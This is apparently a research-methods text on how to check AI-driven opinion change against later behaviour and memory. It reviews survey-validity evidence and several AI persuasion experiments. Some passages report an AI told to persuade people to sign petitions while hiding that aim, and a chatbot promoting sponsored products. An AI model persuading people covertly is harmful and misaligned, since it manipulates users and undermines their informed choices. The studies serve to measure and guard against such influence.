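Researchers often adjust for past behaviour to remove common causes of attitudes and later behaviour. In studies that Conner and Norman summarise, attitudes correlated at .30 with later behaviour, but at only .14 after this adjustment. For intentions, which are decisions to act, the figures were .42 and .22. The adjustment removes only some of the common causes, and it may also remove some of the attitude's own effect if past behaviour already reflected that attitude.

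Experiments address the problem directly, but for a long time there were hardly any. In *Behavioral Support for Opinion Change*, a presidential address to social psychologists in September 1963, Leon Festinger complained that only a few studies had examined whether attitude change altered later behaviour, and that their results were somewhat contrary to expectations. He suspected that an opinion changed by a single message would fade, or have no consequences, unless something in the person's surroundings also changed to support it.

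In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, Webb and Sheeran (2006) found 47 experiments that could answer Festinger's question for intentions. Each randomly assigned people to a treatment or comparison group, produced a significant difference between the groups' intentions, and then compared their behaviour. On average, the treatments raised intentions by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. If both follow bell curves, the average treated person had a stronger intention than 75 per cent of the comparison group, but did more of the behaviour than 64 per cent.

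Conner and Norman compare this result with those of three reviews. Paschal Sheeran and colleagues reviewed experiments that changed attitudes, Rhodes and Dickau reviewed experiments that changed intentions to exercise, and McDermott and colleagues reviewed experiments that changed intentions about exercise or diet.

| Review | Experimental tests | What the treatments changed | Size of that change | Change in behaviour |
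|---|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and Sheeran, 2006 | 47 | Intentions | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Rhodes and Dickau, 2012 | 11 | Intentions | 0.45 | 0.15 |
| McDermott and colleagues, 2016 | 25 | Intentions | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Sheeran and colleagues, 2016 | 87 | Attitudes | 0.47 | 0.38 |

Behaviour changed less than intentions or attitudes in every review, but this alone doesn't show that the ordinary correlations exaggerate the effect of changing someone's mind. If the .42 correlation between intentions and behaviour were entirely causal, raising intentions by 0.66 standard deviations would raise behaviour by 0.66 × .42, or 0.28 standard deviations, and the experiments found slightly more than that. Webb and Sheeran also kept only experiments in which intentions had changed significantly, which favours those where chance exaggerated that change. They made no such selection for behaviour, so their method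 widened the gap between the two changes.

A more serious problem is that the treatments must have worked partly in ways other than changing intentions, perhaps by making people more confident that they could carry out the behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also examined 15 experiments in which intentions barely changed (by 0.07 standard deviations on average), and behaviour still rose by 0.20. As a rough correction, we can subtract these changes from those in the experiments that did change intentions. That leaves an extra 0.59 standard deviations of intention and 0.16 of behaviour, a ratio of about 0.27, compared with 0.55 (0.36 divided by 0.66) before the correction. The two sets of experiments may differ in other respects, so the lower figure isn't a firm estimate either. But treatments that changed intentions more also tended to change behaviour more (a correlation of .57 across experiments),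 as one would expect if intentions have some effect.

Researchers should be cautious about applying either ratio to AI persuasion. Much of this evidence concerns health, where people decide whether to exercise or attend a screening appointment and see the results for themselves. People with an opinion about public policy often have no opportunity to act on it for months.

### Answers people do not mean

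A well-matched question doesn't help if the answer is insincere. In political surveys, one form of this problem is what political scientists call expressive responding or partisan cheerleading. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to say that the US budget deficit rose under Bill Clinton, although it fell. They may believe this, or they may just want to criticise a Democratic president.

In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (2015), John Bullock, Alan Gerber, Seth Hill and Gregory Huber tested whether rewarding correct answers would narrow the gap between how the two parties' supporters answered factual questions. In their first experiment, each correct answer improved people's chances in a prize draw, and the gap shrank by about 55 per cent. In the second, small cash payments for correct answers reduced it by about 60 per cent. When the researchers also paid a smaller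 sum for "don't know", the reduction was about 80 per cent, and people chose that option nearly half the time.

In *You Cannot Be Serious* (2015), Markus Prior, Gaurav Sood and Kabir Khanna asked national samples about economic conditions such as unemployment. They offered some people money for correct answers and showed others an on-screen appeal to be accurate. Both significantly reduced partisan differences, even though the appeal offered no reward. Prior and colleagues concluded that many people treat factual questions about the economy as a chance to give an opinion unless prompted to do otherwise.

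Paying respondents for correct answers can change what they say, but their answers still don't fully reveal their beliefs. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a correct one earns a dollar, and a respondent values praising her party at 20 cents. If she thinks the party-friendly answer has a probability p of being right, switching to the other answer raises her expected earnings by (1 − p) − p, or 1 − 2p dollars. She switches only if that exceeds 20 cents, so p must be below 0.4. At 0.45 she still gives the party-friendly answer, though she thinks it is probably wrong, and at 0.35 she gives the same answer as someone who is certain the party-friendly one is wrong.

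Paying people to answer "don't know" helps separate ignorance from knowledge. With five possible answers, a person with no idea can expect 20 cents from a guess, so she does better to take 33 cents for "don't know", while a person who is 60 per cent sure does better to answer. The large number of paid "don't knows" therefore suggests that many partisan answers reflected little knowledge or belief either way. A chatbot could easily change such answers without changing anything a person relies on.

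Critics reply that payment may make answers insincere in a new way. Someone convinced that the official unemployment figures are false may still enter the official figure because he knows the researchers will pay for it. The gap then shrinks although his belief hasn't changed. In *Telling the Truth about Believing the Lies?* (2018), Adam Berinsky tried other ways of discouraging expressive answers. He asked Republicans whether Barack Obama was a Muslim and Democrats whether government officials had known about the attacks of 11 September 2001 in advance, and found very little expressive responding. In *Partisan Gaps in Political Information and Information-Seeking Behavior* (2021), Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar combined payment with a chance to look up the answer. Payment reduced the factual divide only modestly, and people continued to choose sources that suited their party even when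 they could earn money for correct answers.

Some expressive responding certainly occurs. Just after Donald Trump's inauguration in 2017, Brian Schaffner and Samantha Luks showed Americans two unlabelled crowd photographs, one from Trump's inauguration and one from Barack Obama's first, and asked which contained more people. The Obama photograph obviously did, so ignorance could not explain a wrong answer. About 15 per cent of Trump voters chose the Trump photograph, compared with 2 per cent of Hillary Clinton's voters.

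The share of insincere answers probably varies widely with the question. It seems to be large for half-remembered economic statistics, where people have little to lose by giving the answer that favours their party, and small for rumours that some people sincerely believe. A persuasion study on a partisan subject should therefore test its own questions by offering a random half of both the treated and control groups payment for correct answers, then checking whether the payment changes the treatment effect.

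This works only for questions of fact, since nobody can pay Ruth for the correct opinion of the traffic charge. But much of the chatbot's case consists of predictions, such as that buses will run faster. Researchers can ask for the probability q that the council's published figures will show faster buses next spring, and pay

1 − (outcome − q)²

dollars, where the outcome is 1 if they do and 0 if they don't. If Ruth's real probability is p, her expected payment is 1 − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q². This is highest when q = p, so an honest answer earns her the most on average. The published figures decide the payment, so guessing the researchers' own view gains her nothing, though she may still bet on what the council will publish instead of what she expects to see from the bus stop.

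### Expectations with money at stake

Economists can compare some survey answers with decisions people make for their own reasons. In *Five Facts about Beliefs and Portfolios* (2021), Stefano Giglio, Matteo Maggiori, Johannes Stroebel and Stephen Utkus repeatedly asked clients of the investment company Vanguard what stock returns they expected, and matched the answers to the clients' accounts. More optimistic investors held more shares, but the link was weak. An investor who expected returns one percentage point higher over the next year held about 0.7 percentage points more of their portfolio in shares.

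A standard formula for how much a rational investor should hold in shares is

share = (expected return − safe return) / (risk aversion × variance of returns).

For an investor with a risk aversion of 4 and returns whose standard deviation is 20 per cent, each extra percentage point of expected return should add 1/(4 × 0.04), or 6.25 percentage points, to the share of the portfolio held in stocks. The observed response was about a ninth of that. Noise in the survey answers explains some of the shortfall, but inertia was also important. Changes in expectations did little to predict when people would trade, but they helped predict the direction and size of the trades people made. The link between expectations and stock holdings was stronger among investors who traded often, paid attention to their accounts and felt confident in their expectations.

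An investor who has become more pessimistic but hasn't logged in to her account looks the same in trading records as one who never changed her mind. A persuasion study should therefore record whether participants had an opportunity to act.

Stated expectations predict behavior better when researchers give people an opportunity to act on them. In *Inflation Expectations and Behavior* (2015), Olivier Armantier and colleagues asked Americans how much inflation they expected, then had them choose between investments with real payouts, one fixed and one that depended on future inflation. Most people chose roughly as economic theory would predict from their stated expectations. People who changed their forecasts between two surveys also tended to change their choices to match. Those whose choices made no sense given their forecasts tended to have less education and lower numeracy scores.

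The experiment follows the correspondence principle closely, because the same quantity determined both the right forecast and the right investment, and people had to decide on the spot. It shows that people's answers reflected real beliefs that they could use when a decision called for them, but not that they consult those beliefs when choosing a mortgage.

Even when a question names the exact act, the answers can predict it badly. In *Vote Self-Prediction Hardly Predicts Who Will Vote, and Is (Misleadingly) Unbiased* (2014), Todd Rogers and Masa Aida compared 29,403 Americans' forecasts of whether they would vote, given before three elections, with official voting records. Many people who expected to vote did not, and between 29 and 56 per cent of those who said they would not vote voted anyway, depending on the election. Both past voting and people's memory of whether they had voted before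 predicted turnout better than their forecasts did.

The errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the turnout forecast can look accurate even when many people's answers don't match whether they vote. This matters for persuasion studies that use "Will you vote?" as their outcome, because a chatbot could raise the number of people who say yes without increasing turnout.

### When a survey answer can stand in for behaviour

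To predict from a survey whether Ruth will act, a researcher should ask about something she can easily do, name the place and month, and ask again in a later wave. Her answer is good evidence if she gives it both times, has some experience of the matter, and has little to gain by pretending. It should also add information beyond her past behavior. If she signs every petition for better buses, the researcher learns almost nothing new when she says she will sign this one.

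Researchers need more than a correlation between survey answers and behaviour to judge whether a chatbot has changed what people do. Medical researchers face a similar problem when they use cholesterol levels to stand in for heart attacks. They need evidence that treatments that lower cholesterol also prevent heart attacks, not just that people with high cholesterol have more of them, and a new treatment must work in much the same way as the old ones. Similarly, a survey answer can stand in for behaviour once experiments with similar conversations have shown how much the behaviour changes when the answer does. Schuman and Johnson's review *Attitudes and behavior* (1976) concluded from older evidence that attitudes matter but that answers about them cannot serve as "mechanical substitutes" for measures of behaviour.

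Researchers have a strong temptation to treat stated opinion as a substitute for behaviour, because changes in behaviour take much larger samples to detect. A lasting effect of two points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25 is 0.08 standard deviations. If the ratios of 0.27 and 0.55 from the intention experiments applied to it, behaviour would change by about 0.02 to 0.04 standard deviations, or one to two percentage points for a petition that half of people sign. Detecting a difference of two percentage points takes about 9,800 completers per group, compared with 880 for the two-point change in ratings.

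## Checking AI-caused opinion change against behaviour

In a behavioural check, researchers give participants a real opportunity to act on the opinion an AI argued for, then compare how many people in the persuasion and control groups take it. The result depends heavily on which act the researchers choose.

### Building the check

The behaviour measured should match the opinion question. If participants rate the traffic charge, they should get a chance to act for or against that charge in their own city. A donation to a national environmental charity would be a poor match under the correspondence principle, because Ruth might want the charge to improve her bus journey but have no interest in the charity.

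It also helps to let participants choose between causes, because a chatbot that leaves people feeling generous may increase donations to almost anything. If Ruth can send £1 to the campaign for the charge, to the campaign against it or to a food bank, researchers can see whether her preference between them has changed. In the first experiment of *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, by Kobi Hackenburg, Luke Hewitt and colleagues, participants raised money for the organisation behind a petition and could then switch it to GiveWell, a charity evaluator. Those who had talked to a persuasive AI were 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave the money with the original organisation.

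The act has to require people to give something up, and a pilot can show how much. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, people who had chosen an e-book could keep it or take cash. Almost everyone in the pilot took the cash when it was $2, so the researchers lowered it to $1, at which about 35 per cent kept the book. An effect is harder to detect when hardly anyone performs the act. Suppose willingness to act is normally distributed and persuasion raises everyone's by 0.2 standard deviations. If half the control group performs the act, persuasion would raise the share to 58 per cent, and detecting that increase takes about 600 completers per group. If only 5 per cent of the control group performs it, the share would rise to 7.4 per cent, which takes about 1,550 completers per group to detect.

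The e-book study also shows what researchers can learn by putting a price on a free choice. When a chatbot promoted sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of people who used an ordinary search page. People could then keep their book or trade it for a dollar. If nobody had wanted the extra sponsored books, the share keeping their book would have been about 14 percentage points lower in the chatbot group. The groups did not differ significantly in how many kept their book, so the chatbot seems to have changed which book people wanted. But when the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and offered the dollar again, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books. Most people had taken the dollar the first time, so choosing a book was a light commitment.

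Researchers can offer participants several actions that require increasing commitment. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies that did this, with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI about public policy, finance or health. They then decided whether to make a commitment in principle and whether to commit money. Some people will make the first commitment but refuse the second, which a study with only one action would miss. The control group read information cards that also favoured one side, so these studies measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading.

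Researchers should record behaviour directly, since people may say they signed a petition when they did not. In the petition experiments, participants first said whether they wished to sign. Those who said yes could go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates from the organisation and submit the form. They could stop at any stage, and the researchers counted only people who finished.

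Researchers should measure behaviour again at a later wave. This is harder than repeating a rating, because a participant can't sign the same petition twice, and someone who gave money in March may feel in June that she has done her share. Researchers can instead offer a random half of each group the chance to sign or donate straight after the conversation, and offer it to the other half for the first time three months later. Comparing the treatment effects in the two halves then shows how much the influence on behaviour has faded, without an earlier act affecting a later one.

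Researchers can sometimes use existing records instead of creating a new opportunity to observe behaviour. *Directional AI Advice* (2026) reports an experiment in which some patients had access to a chatbot that stopped working after their visit to the doctor. The researchers followed the patients' medical care three to six months later. Access to the chatbot had not changed whether or how often patients came back, but it still affected diagnostic testing among those who did. Demand effects are unlikely in data like these, because nobody asked the patients for an answer. The cause of the lasting effect is less clear. The researchers suggest that one exposure may have changed what patients wanted from their doctors, or that patients may have later used other AI tools.

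### Petitions, donations, purchases and votes

| Act | Cost to the participant | What researchers can verify | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | A few minutes, a name and later emails | That the person submitted the form, but not that the name is genuine | Links a name to a political opinion |
| Donating a bonus | The money given up | The exact sum, because the researchers pay it | Needs no name |
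| Buying or keeping a product | The price, or the cash refused | The exact choice, if the researchers supply the product | Little risk within a study, but shopping records reveal far more |
| Voting | Time and usually a trip | Turnout, from official records in some countries, but not the choice | Needs a name and address to find the record |

Signing a petition is often the behaviour that most closely matches an opinion about policy. It also creates the most awkward privacy problem, because signing reveals to an outside organisation what a named person thinks. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues passed the names and email addresses to the petition site without storing them. Researchers who do this can still record whether each participant signed, using a study number, but they can't check later whether the person used a real name.

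Donations are easier to repeat and measure, and the amount given is more informative than a yes or no. But participants usually donate from a bonus they received minutes earlier, and they may give away the researchers' money more readily than their own.

Voting has the most serious consequences, but official records can't show whether Ruth voted for the councillor who supports the charge. A chatbot could change who she votes for without changing whether she votes, or the reverse. Linking people to records also introduces errors. If researchers fail to find the records of 10 per cent of voters in each group and count them as non-voters, a true effect of two percentage points on turnout will appear as 1.8. Researchers could study vote choice by randomly assigning whole neighbourhoods and comparing their published results, but that would require an experiment the size of a campaign.

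### The petition experiments

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues recruited 14,779 UK adults for two experiments, some of whom took part in both. Each person talked with an AI about one of eight real petitions, on subjects such as nuclear war, the voting system and the treatment of pigs. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade the person to sign without revealing that aim. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average.

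The persuasive conversations raised petition signing by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment, in September 2025, and by 19.7 points in the second, in March 2026. The researchers changed the prompts, two of the petitions and most of the AI models between the experiments, so the larger effect doesn't show that newer models are better at getting people to sign.

Effects on other acts were smaller. In the first experiment, the AI led participants to give an extra 4.9 per cent of their study bonus, about eight pence, to the organisation. Participants could also click a button up to 100 times to raise more money for it. The AI added 2.3 clicks, but this effect was not significant when the petition on child poverty was excluded. The AI had argued for signing the petition, not for these other acts, so a study that measured only clicks would have greatly understated its influence on behaviour.

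The AI also changed opinions of the petitions, but too little to explain the signatures in any simple way. In the second experiment, support rose by 0.15 standard deviations. Suppose opinions follow a bell curve, everyone moves by about the same amount, and people sign once their support passes some threshold. A shift of that size can then move at most 6 per cent of people past the threshold, less than a third of the observed increase in signing. The rest must have come from people near the threshold moving much further than average, or from something other than support for the petition. For example, the AI could have turned vague sympathy into a plan to sign, or made refusing feel awkward.

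### Correlations across conditions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* claims that the AI's effects on support for a petition and on signing it were uncorrelated. The first experiment combined five models with three kinds of prompt, giving 15 persuasive conditions. For each condition, the researchers estimated the effect on support and the effect on signing. The correlation between the two sets of effects was .05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was .18.

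If effects on opinion don't indicate effects on behaviour, a developer who tests prompts by their effect on ratings may choose the wrong one, and a regulator who does the same may worry about the wrong one. But 15 and eight are very small numbers from which to estimate a correlation. An approximate 95 per cent interval comes from converting r to

z = ½ × ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)],

adding and subtracting 1.96/√(k − 3), where k is the number of conditions, and converting back.

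| Experiment | Conditions | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | .05 | −.47 to .55 |
| Second | 8 | .18 | −.60 to .79 |
| Both combined | 23 | .09 | −.37 to .51 |

The results are therefore compatible with no relationship, a moderate negative one or a fairly strong positive one. The researchers are right that they found no evidence of a correlation, but they go too far in their heading when they call the effects uncorrelated.

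Noise in the estimated effects also pulls the correlation towards zero:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of opinion effects × reliability of signing effects).

The second experiment gives a rough estimate of how reliable the signing effects are. A test of whether the eight strategies differed in their effect on signing gave a chi-squared statistic of 22.4, and noise alone would produce about 7 on average. So roughly 7/22.4, or 31 per cent, of the variation between strategies was noise, which leaves a reliability of .69. Even if the opinion effects contained no noise, a true correlation of .5 between them and the signing effects would appear as about .42.

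The problem was probably worse in the first experiment, which had only about 430 people per condition. The signing rate in each condition would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. If the true effects had a standard deviation of two points, reliability would be .43 and a true correlation of .5 would appear as .33.

Other results from the same experiments are better evidence that opinion and signing respond to different things, because they draw on many people, while the correlations draw on far fewer conditions. In the first experiment, a prompt telling the AI to provide information about the issue raised support by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for randomly chosen prompts, but the two had almost the same effect on signing (about 12 and 13 percentage points). In the second, the information strategy was among the best at changing opinions but the worst at producing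 signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with an average of about 20 for the others and 23.7 for a prompt that let the AI combine all the strategies.

The pattern is similar for how much people said they had learned. Across the 15 conditions, average self-reported learning correlated at .87 (interval .64 to .96) with effects on opinion and at −.15 (−.61 to .39) with effects on signing. The intervals don't overlap. Part of the first correlation may arise because people who enjoyed a conversation gave high ratings on both questions, but self-reported learning evidently predicted effects on opinion much better than effects on signing.

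### Why people and conditions can give different answers

Older research on attitudes and behaviour measured correlations across people, whereas the petition experiments measured them across conditions, and the two can differ completely.

Suppose three prompts for an AI raise the average rating of the charge by one, five and nine points, and the share of people who sign by 15, 16 and 15 percentage points. The correlation between these two effects across the prompts is zero. But among the people who talked to the AI under each prompt, 60 per cent of supporters might sign, compared with only 20 per cent of opponents. A campaigner could then use people's ratings to predict who will sign, but couldn't use the average change in ratings to choose the prompt that would get the most signatures.

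Conversely, effects on opinion and signing can rise together from prompt to prompt even when the people who changed their minds are not the people who signed. This could happen if prompts that are unusually good at winning over opponents are also unusually good at getting existing supporters to sign.

### Winning over opponents and mobilising supporters

A similar division appeared in the petition experiments. Opinions moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, while signing increased mainly among people who had. The researchers counted people as supporters if their baseline agreement was above 5 on a seven-point scale. They liken the result to the distinction political scientists draw between persuading people and mobilising those who already agree.

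Supporters' opinions changed less, and a check reported by the researchers suggests that this wasn't only because they had little room to move up the scale. Signatures may have come mostly from supporters because they started closer to the point of signing. If people sign once their rating of the traffic charge reaches 80, and the chatbot raises every rating by ten points, a neighbour who starts at 75 will sign, while Ruth, who goes from 40 to 50, won't. The concentration of signatures among supporters therefore doesn't require a separate psychological process, although the small rise in support suggests that something besides opinion also affected signing.

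A signature from someone who already supported the charge is weak evidence that the chatbot changed her beliefs. She may have believed in the charge for years and never come across a petition. Researchers should therefore report the effect on behaviour separately for baseline opponents and supporters, and offer opponents an action they might realistically take. Ruth at 50 probably won't campaign for the charge, but she might split £1 evenly between the campaigns for and against it, when she would once have given it all to the campaign against.

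### Donations and a second decision months later

The fourth study in Hackenburg and colleagues' expert-persuader experiments measured behaviour on two occasions. Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 professional canvassers to raise money for Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had fundraised for seven years. The AI had instructions to explain what individual donations achieve. After a text conversation (median length ten minutes), each participant decided how much of a £1 bonus to donate. In total, 1,528 people talked to the AI, 1,019 talked to a canvasser and 341 were in the control group.

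The AI raised donations by 21.3 percentage points of the bonus (interval 16.6 to 26.0), or about 21 pence per person. The canvassers raised them by 6.6 points (1.5 to 11.6). The AI's 14.7-point advantage came mainly from larger gifts and partly from more people giving. Participants also rated the AI higher than the canvassers on all seven persuasion techniques they were asked about, including several it had not been instructed to use. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these ratings may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced, so they are poor evidence of which technique worked.

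About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants a new £1 bonus and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect of either the AI or the canvassers. The AI's advantage over the canvassers was 1.4 points, with an interval from −2.2 to +5.0. The top of that interval is about a third of the original 14.7-point advantage, so the result rules out most of that advantage having lasted. It is still consistent with an AI advantage of five pence in the pound, no difference, or a canvasser advantage of two pence.

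The follow-up result is also consistent with the effect on behaviour fading at the same rate as the effect on opinion. In the other three studies, 14 per cent of AI's effect on opinions remained after five to ten months. If 14 per cent of AI's advantage over the canvassers in donations had also remained, the difference would be 2.1 points, close to the estimate of 1.4. The follow-up therefore gives no reason to think the effect on behaviour disappeared while the effect on opinion lasted.

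The comparison with the control group is less informative because that group was small. Fourteen per cent of the AI's 21.3-point effect would be three points. On the day, the interval for the AI's effect extended 4.7 points either side of the estimate. If it widened at the follow-up in the same proportion as the interval for the AI–canvasser difference, it extended about five points either side, too wide to detect a three-point effect. Donations had a standard deviation of about 40 points, so detecting such an effect reliably would take about 2,800 completers per group, eight times the size of the original control group.

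The second donation involved the same charity and the same sum as the first, but the first gift may have affected the second in either direction. Because the study's main outcome was a donation, not an opinion of the charity, the study can show whether the AI's influence on giving lasted, but not whether people who kept a changed opinion continued to act on it.

### The avatar study

Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Whale You Go Green?*, measured both choices and attitudes again after about two months. They randomly assigned 576 Americans to one of six groups. Four groups each spoke for at least five minutes with a different animated, voiced AI character: a beluga whale, the activist Greta Thunberg, the actor Emma Watson or an unnamed woman. A fifth group typed messages to a chatbot, and the control group had no conversation.

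Before and after the session, participants chose between two pictured products in each of four categories, including shampoo and snacks. The products in each pair cost the same, but one had less packaging. The score was the number of lower-packaging products chosen, from 0 to 4. The table shows differences from the control group, adjusted for earlier scores and personal characteristics.

| Group | Right after the first session (576 people) | About two months later (287 people) |
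|---|---|---|
| Beluga whale | +0.49 (0.22 to 0.76) | +0.66 (0.22 to 1.10) |
| Greta Thunberg | +0.61 (0.34 to 0.88) | +0.45 (−0.02 to 0.92) |
| Emma Watson | +0.48 (0.21 to 0.75) | +0.29 (−0.18 to 0.76) |
| Unnamed woman | +0.40 (0.14 to 0.66) | +0.26 (−0.24 to 0.76) |
| Text chatbot | 0.00 (−0.28 to 0.28) | −0.05 (−0.50 to 0.40) |

At the follow-up, only the whale group was significantly ahead of the control group. That doesn't show that the whale's effect lasted better than the other characters' effects, because one group can differ significantly from the control when another doesn't, even if the two groups don't differ significantly from each other. The same problem undermined the claim about narrative arguments in the kidney-market study. Compared directly with the average of the other three characters, the whale was ahead by 0.33 products, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.66.

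The result for attitudes was weaker. Immediately after the session, the whale raised pro-environmental attitudes by 0.36 of a step on a seven-point scale. Two months later the estimate was 0.29 (−0.04 to 0.62), and no group differed significantly from the control group. The later estimate is nearly as large as the first and very imprecise, so these results don't show that attitudes returned to their earlier level while the choices changed permanently.

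Poonsiriwong and Pataranutaporn warn that the follow-up doesn't measure how long the first conversation's effect lasted, because participants could have another session with the same character in August 2026, between the two waves. The later scores therefore reflect a sequence of conversations. A technical fault left usable records from that session for only 142 people, too few for the planned comparisons. Among the people who returned, the whale group's average gain since baseline was 0.26 products larger than the control group's after the first session and 0.49 larger at the follow-up. These differences are unadjusted and the groups had no more than 50 people each, so the growth could be chance, but a second conversation could also have caused it.

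The researchers also make clear that choosing products on a screen differs from shopping. Nobody paid for anything or received a product, and participants made their choices shortly after a conversation about packaging. The control group's score also rose by 0.57 in the first session, even though that group had no conversation, perhaps because people worked out what the pictures were meant to test. Participants could choose products to please the researchers as easily as they could adjust their answers on a rating scale. None of the conversations significantly changed the share of a bonus that people pledged to a climate cause. The pledge was also only a statement of willingness, but people had to think about giving up money to make it.

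Half the original sample didn't return. Those who did were older and more conscientious on average, but return rates (46 to 55 per cent) and returners' baseline characteristics were similar across the groups. Uneven dropout is therefore a less likely explanation for the whale's result, although a follow-up with about 50 people in each group could miss a sizeable imbalance. To make the choices a proper behavioural check, the researchers could have given participants a few dollars to spend and posted them the soap they picked.

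### What an immediate act shows

If Ruth signs a petition five minutes after talking to a chatbot, the conversation may have changed what she believes, given her an occasion to act on what she already believed, or made it uncomfortable to say no. Random assignment shows that the conversations caused extra signatures, but not which of these effects produced them. People are less likely to sign merely out of politeness when they have to give something up, but a name and an email address are little to give, as Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues acknowledge.

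An act taken right after a conversation can matter a great deal even if the change of opinion fades. A signature stays on a petition after the signer loses enthusiasm, and a charity keeps a donation. If someone consults a chatbot on the morning of an election, an influence that lasts only until the polls close can change their vote. Researchers who want to know what such a conversation can achieve should measure the act immediately.

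A delayed act is a stronger test of lasting belief than an immediate one. If the persuasion group still signs more often than the control group three months later, momentary compliance can't easily explain the difference. A difference among people who opposed the charge at baseline would be especially good evidence that the conversation changed a belief they act on.

Researchers learn less from finding no delayed effect than from finding one, because people may still hold the new opinion but have forgotten to act, or the sample may be too small. Researchers can reduce the first problem by giving everyone a chance to act at the later wave and asking them to rate their opinion at the same time. The sample size needed depends on how much of the effect is left. If 69 per cent of the people in the second petition experiment returned, as in the opinion follow-up, and could sign a new petition on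 the same subject, the study could reliably detect an effect as small as about 4.2 percentage points, roughly a fifth of the original 19.7. It would clearly detect an effect on signing that faded like GPT-4o's effect on opinions, with about 40 per cent left after a month, but would probably miss one that had shrunk to 14 per cent of its original size.

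## Checking opinion change against memory

Ruth's later ratings and her signature on a petition show what she says and does, but not whether she knows that a chatbot influenced her. Researchers can test her memory at a later wave. Asking her to recall her baseline rating shows whether she knows her opinion changed. Asking her to repeat the chatbot's arguments shows whether she still has reasons she could give her brother-in-law. Asking what she remembers of the conversation shows whether she still connects her opinion with its source, and so whether she could discount it.

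### Remembering an earlier opinion

People who have changed their minds often remember having held the new view all along. In 1970 the psychologists Bem and McConnell had students write essays against their own position on how much control students should have over university courses. They then asked some students for their present view and others for the view they had given a week earlier. The essays had changed the students' opinions, but the views they remembered matched the new opinions.

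Goethals and Reckman found the same pattern in 1973 when they studied high school students' opinions on bussing pupils to integrate schools. Students discussed the subject in small, like-minded groups, each joined by a confederate of the researchers who argued strongly for the other side. The students moved towards the confederate's position, and then recalled their original opinions as closer to their new ones than to those they had first stated.

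Gregory Markus showed in 1986 that this also happens outside the laboratory. He used a long-running US panel of former high school students and their parents. In 1982, they tried to recall the political positions they had given in 1973, and their recollections were closer to their 1982 positions than to their 1973 ones. Some of that mismatch must come from noise in the 1973 answers, since nobody can remember a position they ticked by chance.

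Wolfe and Williams (2018), in *Poor metacognitive awareness of belief change*, recorded students' original belief, their new belief and their memory of the original. They chose US undergraduates who had firmly agreed or disagreed, on a nine-point scale, that spanking is an effective way to discipline a child. Six to 11 weeks later, the students read an article of about 1,900 words that argued for one side, rated their belief again, and tried to circle the number they had given at the start of the semester. In the table, 1 is the most extreme version of a student's original view and 5 is unsure.

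| Experiment | Article | Recorded belief | Belief after reading | Remembered belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (128 students) | Opposed their view | 2.23 | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| First | Supported their view | 2.06 | 2.48 | 2.48 |
| Second (117 students) | Opposed their view | 2.18 | 3.92 | 3.48 |
| Second | Supported their view | 2.33 | 2.65 | 2.75 |

Students who read an opposing article remembered their original belief as much milder than they had reported. But students whose article agreed with them also remembered theirs as milder, by 0.42 of a step in both experiments. Wolfe and Williams had selected people with extreme answers, so regression to the mean probably explains much of that 0.42. Subtracting the 0.42 leaves a shift in memory of about 0.9 of a step, compared with a shift in belief of about 1.4. The remembered starting point had moved roughly two thirds of the way towards the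 new belief.

The psychologist Michael Ross suggested in 1989 that people work out their past opinions from their present ones, using an assumption about how much they tend to change. Most people assume that their opinions are stable, so they can underestimate how much they have changed, but people who expect change can overestimate it. In a 1984 experiment by Conway and Ross, students who had taken an ineffective study skills course remembered their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time. A participant who believes the chatbot changed her mind might likewise exaggerate how much her opinion changed.

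### Recall error

Recall error is the remembered baseline minus the recorded one. Suppose Ruth's recorded baseline is 40, she now rates the charge at 53, and she remembers starting at 50. Then

recall error = 50 − 40 = 10 points

measured change = 53 − 40 = 13 points

remembered change = 53 − 50 = 3 points.

A researcher who relied on the participant's memory would miss 10 of the 13 points of change. If people failed to recall two thirds of every change, as they did with the spanking articles, the 1.9-point effect that Hackenburg and colleagues found after five to ten months would look like about 0.6 points.

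One person's recall error is hard to interpret because the recorded baseline contains noise. If Ruth usually rates the charge at 45 but happened to enter 40 that day, half of her recall error comes from the baseline rating, not her memory. This noise also creates a spurious correlation between opinion change and recall error. Suppose nobody's opinion changes, everyone remembers their usual opinion perfectly, and the baseline and follow-up ratings contain random error of the same size. A low baseline then makes both the measured change and the recall error too high, and the two correlate at 1/√2, or about .71.

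This problem affects Wolfe and Williams's conclusion that the opposing articles distorted memory by changing beliefs. Their analysis relates two differences that both use the same initial rating, so some of the relationship is automatic. Their main finding is based on the comparison between students randomly assigned to opposing and supporting articles, which doesn't have this flaw.

Persuasion researchers can make the same comparison. If treated people later remember a higher average baseline than controls do, by more than chance would explain, the conversation caused the difference. This would also be some evidence that people aren't keeping their ratings high to look consistent with having been persuaded, because people doing that should remember starting lower. Treated people could still be repeating their last answer without remembering their first.

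### Asking people how much they changed

Asking Ruth in the summer whether the chatbot made her more or less favourable to the charge can't replace the baseline survey, though it would be cheaper. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) shows that people asked how their attitude changed often report their current attitude instead. A resident who has always liked the charge may say the chatbot made her more favourable to it, even though her opinion hasn't changed.

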